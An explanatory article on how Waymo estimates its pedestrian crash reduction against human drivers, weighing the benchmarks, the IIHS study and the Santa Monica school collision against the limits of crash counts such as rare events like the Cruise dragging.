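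Pedestrian injuries are common enough to compare with human drivers' record. Waymo counts seven crashes involving its cars in which a pedestrian was injured, 93% fewer than the 93 it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. If the figure of 93 is right, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 84% and 97%. An earlier Waymo analysis found a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles, so the result has held steady while the mileage grew almost fivefold.

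Deaths may or may not have fallen by the same proportion. Pedestrians die mostly in the dark and often on fast roads, so fatal crashes are not a random sample of the crashes that injure pedestrians. Jackson and colleagues report that over five years 56.7% of crashes with pedestrians crossing expressways were fatal.

The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo correctly explains that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group to show a difference, but this means the record describes a mixture of older systems. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's total was over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would need about six more years to reach 1.5 billion, and the software will change many times before then.

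### How Waymo estimates the human figure

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human count to allow for this. It doesn't need to adjust its own count, because companies must report to NHTSA every crash involving an alleged injury.

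Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.5 in the suburbs. If a fifth of human driving is downtown, the average human rate is 0.8. If four-fifths of the robotaxi driving is downtown, the robotaxis should be compared with a human rate of 1.7. Waymo makes this adjustment using small squares of the map.

These choices are reasonable, but they strongly affect the expected number of crashes. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, expected pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63. The adjustment for location probably has a larger effect, because people walk mostly in dense areas.

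Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download its crash list and mileage. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of insurance claims, which found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. The most independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body that ran the reflective-clothing tests. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024.

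Driverless-car companies report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of 736 crashes from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

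One of the 64 involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The margin of error runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers to 69% more, so the study supports Waymo's claim about crashes in general but can't show whether its claim about pedestrians is true.

The IIHS study is still useful for checking Waymo's benchmark. The human drivers in the study had 0.08 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's 93 expected crashes work out to 0.34 per million miles. The table applies three versions of the human rate to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

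| Human rate | Pedestrian crashes expected | Reduction, given Waymo's seven |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own benchmark | 93 | 93% |
| Waymo's, without unreported crashes | 63 | 89% |
| Police-reported rate from IIHS | 23 | 69% |

The last row probably understates Waymo's advantage. The IIHS rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk, and some of Waymo's seven crashes may have been too minor for anyone to call the police. But the choice of benchmark changes the expected number fourfold, which adds more uncertainty than chance does. Even with the lowest rate, and allowing for chance, Waymo's cars would have injured at least a third fewer pedestrians than average drivers.

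"Average drivers" includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than theirs does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Britain's legal standard of a careful and competent driver is higher, but nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for those drivers alone. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". IIHS also wants companies to be required to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation. Of the driverless operators it looked at, only Waymo published enough data to calculate a crash rate, and IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

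### Fog, snow and construction zones

Waymo's comparison includes almost no snow in either its own figures or the human ones because, Waymo says, its five cities don't get much. Its recent start in Denver and tests in Detroit will add some, but they came after June.

Waymo's data include driving in fog and rain, because San Francisco has plenty of both, but Waymo doesn't report it separately. The human figures are annual averages, not broken down by weather or time of day. They also include crashes during storms, when Waymo sometimes pauses its service, so the pauses may account for part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. IIHS recorded the road surface and found that two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues couldn't turn those shares into crash rates because they didn't know how many miles each group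 drove on wet roads.

A pooled crash count can hide a bad result in an uncommon condition, just as a pooled detection score can. If a condition made up 1% of Waymo's miles, average drivers would have had about one of the 93 pedestrian crashes in that condition. If Waymo's cars hit people there three times as often as human drivers, they would have had about three. Waymo's total could still be seven, a 93% reduction.

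The comparison also provides little evidence about construction zones. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in 2026. Those incidents caused no collisions, so including them would not have changed a crash count. Freeways matter for pedestrian safety because 15% of pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and interstates, according to GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. On city streets, neither Waymo nor IIHS separates crashes in construction zones from the rest.

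Crash counts also leave out near misses. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that describes close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency crews. Near misses happen more often than crashes, so they could give an earlier warning of trouble in fog or roadworks. But human drivers don't record their near misses, so there is little to compare those of self-driving cars with.

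### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

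The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The weather was clear and the road dry. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

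Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked the car to under 6 mph before contact. Using its peer-reviewed model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

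The calculation puts a human driver in the Waymo's place, at the same speed, and starts when the girl appears. The model supplies the driver's reaction time and braking force. With the hard braking assumed in earlier calculations, 7 metres per second squared, the gap between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. Software monitoring every direction could quite believably brake that much sooner than an attentive person.

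But the model assumes the human driver was also going 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo's braking reduced it by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the square of its speed would have been 225, so it would have stopped just short of her if it had started braking at the same point. The modelled human's braking reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver would have needed to be going about 10 mph to stop in time.

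This is rough, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. A slower car would also have arrived later. The girl came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path and might have got clear with another fraction of a second.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation will also examine whether the software keeps to posted speed limits around schools. Locally, critics called for Waymo's suspension, while some safety advocates defended the company, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

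In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was well below the speed limit, and many parents drive faster than that past a school. Against it, the queue hid the far side of the street, and the software had just stopped the car at the school's front door. Measuring how fast people drive along 24th Street at 8:30 on a school day, and running the model from each of those speeds, could settle the argument. Waymo's comparison understates the car's advantage if most people drive at 20 mph or more, and overstates it if most drive very slowly past the queue.

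The collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injuries in Waymo's data, but the crash count doesn't distinguish it from a crash that no driver could have made less severe.

### The Cruise dragging

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further, and they count this crash and Uber's in Tempe as two that were enough to end driverless programmes.

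Pulling over after a crash is normally right, but here the software needed to work out that a person was under the car. That situation arises only after a rare collision. If it comes up once in 50 million miles, a fleet that has driven 5 million miles has a 90% chance of never having met it, so the fleet's crash record can be excellent even if its software has the fault. Teoh and colleagues list 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, and only two involved a pedestrian. Crash counts also don't distinguish a car that stays where it stops after a crash from one that drives on.

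A situation that arises once every 50 million miles would be expected about five times in 271 million miles. In August 2026 Waymo had a crash similar to the first part of the Cruise crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and that he died. Dallas is not among the five cities in Waymo's published comparison, and the crash happened after the comparison's data ends. If Waymo adds Dallas, the death will count, because the company includes crashes regardless of fault.
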